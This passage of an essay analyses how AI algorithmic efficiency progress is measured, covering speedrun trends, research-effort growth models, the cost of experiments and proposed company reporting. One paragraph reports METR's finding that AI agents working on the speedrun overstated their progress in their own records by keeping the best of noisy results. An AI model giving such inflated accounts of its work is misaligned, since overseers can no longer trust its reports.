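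Estimates can also err in the opposite direction, by counting small-scale gains that disappear at a larger scale. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, which shares an author with the Gundlach study, uses the speedrun to estimate progress at a fixed small scale. It finds that from 2019 to 2026 efficiency improved about 1.6-fold a year with the training data held constant, or very roughly 2.2-fold with better use of data included. Some of the speedrun's gains may come from hyperparameter tricks that work only for a model of that size, and a trend based on the speedrun would count them as algorithmic progress.

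Cunningham and colleagues accept that past gains were biased toward large scale, but offer another possible reason. Companies were buying more and more computing power, so they had a strong incentive to look for methods that use it well. If their budgets had stayed small, they might have found more improvements that work at small scale. In that case, the results depend partly on which improvements researchers looked for, and not only on which ones existed.

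### Experiments as an input to research

Economists who model AI research count development separately. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, efficiency is one divided by the training computation needed for a given capability, so it covers only the final run. Experiments appear on the other side of the equation, as an input. Research effort grows at the rate

g_R = S_L · g_L + S_E · g_E + S_K · g_K

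where L stands for human researchers, E for computation used in experiments and K for computation used to run AI systems that help with research. Each g is a growth rate and each S is that input's share of spending. If efficiency grows at the rate g_A, the return to research is g_A/g_R when growth is steady. A return of 1 means that efficiency doubles each time research effort doubles.

This is a good reason not to add development costs to every measure of progress. In such a model, final-run efficiency is what research produces and experiments are part of what it takes. Including experiments in both would count them twice. But it works only if somebody measures the experiments, and most of the data are missing:

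- For computation used to run AI research assistants, Cunningham and colleagues found no spending data at all. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for coding assistance had grown 100-fold in six months, but it did not disclose the share itself.
- For total research spending, there are figures for several companies but none that show how it changes over time.
- There is no suitable price index. Computing gets cheaper quickly and wages don't, so growth in spending can't easily be converted into growth in effort.

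Cunningham and colleagues therefore assume that research effort and efficiency both triple every year, which gives a return of exactly 1. They list estimates of progress ranging from 1.5-fold a year for small training runs to 10-fold a year for all kinds of software improvement combined. With the same growth in effort, those estimates would give returns of about 0.4 and 2.1.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) explicitly leaves experiments out of its model. The paper examines whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more chips or researchers. In the model, this requires, among other things, a return above 1 on efficiency research. Tadepalli estimates this return at 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. The estimate counts only staff growth, about 2.4-fold a year, as growth in research effort.

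Including experiments could move the estimate across the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues cite a figure of one third for the share of salaries in the cost of training models. If salaries make up the same share of research spending, and experiments make up the rest and triple every year, research effort grows faster than staff and the return falls from 1.07 to about 0.90. This drop is small compared with Tadepalli's interval, and the paper finds that the rate of efficiency progress is by far the largest source of uncertainty. Still, a forecast this close to the threshold should include experiments, since they are one of the main inputs.

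Experiments can become the largest cost when AI agents do the research. When METR had agents try to improve the speedrun record, experiments made up about 70 to 90% of the cost of most attempts, partly because METR's setup encouraged the agents to run too many. The agents also overstated their progress in their own records, because they kept the best of many noisy results. METR retested the final programs from two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, and found no improvement despite their apparent progress.

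Companies could fill most of these gaps from their own accounts. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures for companies to track, including how they divide computing power among uses and how they split research spending between capital and labour. It describes both as relatively easy to collect. Since the figures are commercially sensitive, it suggests that governments set up confidential reporting and perhaps publish only industry-wide totals.

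### Copying a method and inventing one

A trend in final training runs is the right one to use for developers who can copy a known method. A laboratory that trains a Transformer today doesn't have to repeat the years of work that others did on LSTMs. An estimate of how soon many more developers will be able to afford today's best performance would be too pessimistic if it included the inventors' experiments.

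Copying still takes some experiments. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the leaders to spend a larger share of their research computing budgets on final runs, because they can learn from publications and rumours, train on the output of leading models, or know that something is possible. MiniMax fits this expectation but Z.ai doesn't clearly fit it, and even MiniMax spent most of its budget on other work. For followers, the cost of the final run is therefore a lower limit on the total development cost, and its trend is reliable only if their own multiplier between the two stays about the same.

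Total sample counts are more informative for questions about how quickly new methods can be developed. Suppose a laboratory can use a billion samples a year and each new method takes 500 million in total, so it develops two a year. In the earlier example, final runs shrink fourfold in two years while the multiplier doubles, which halves the total per method to 250 million. The laboratory can then develop four methods a year, whereas someone who looked only at learning curves would expect eight.
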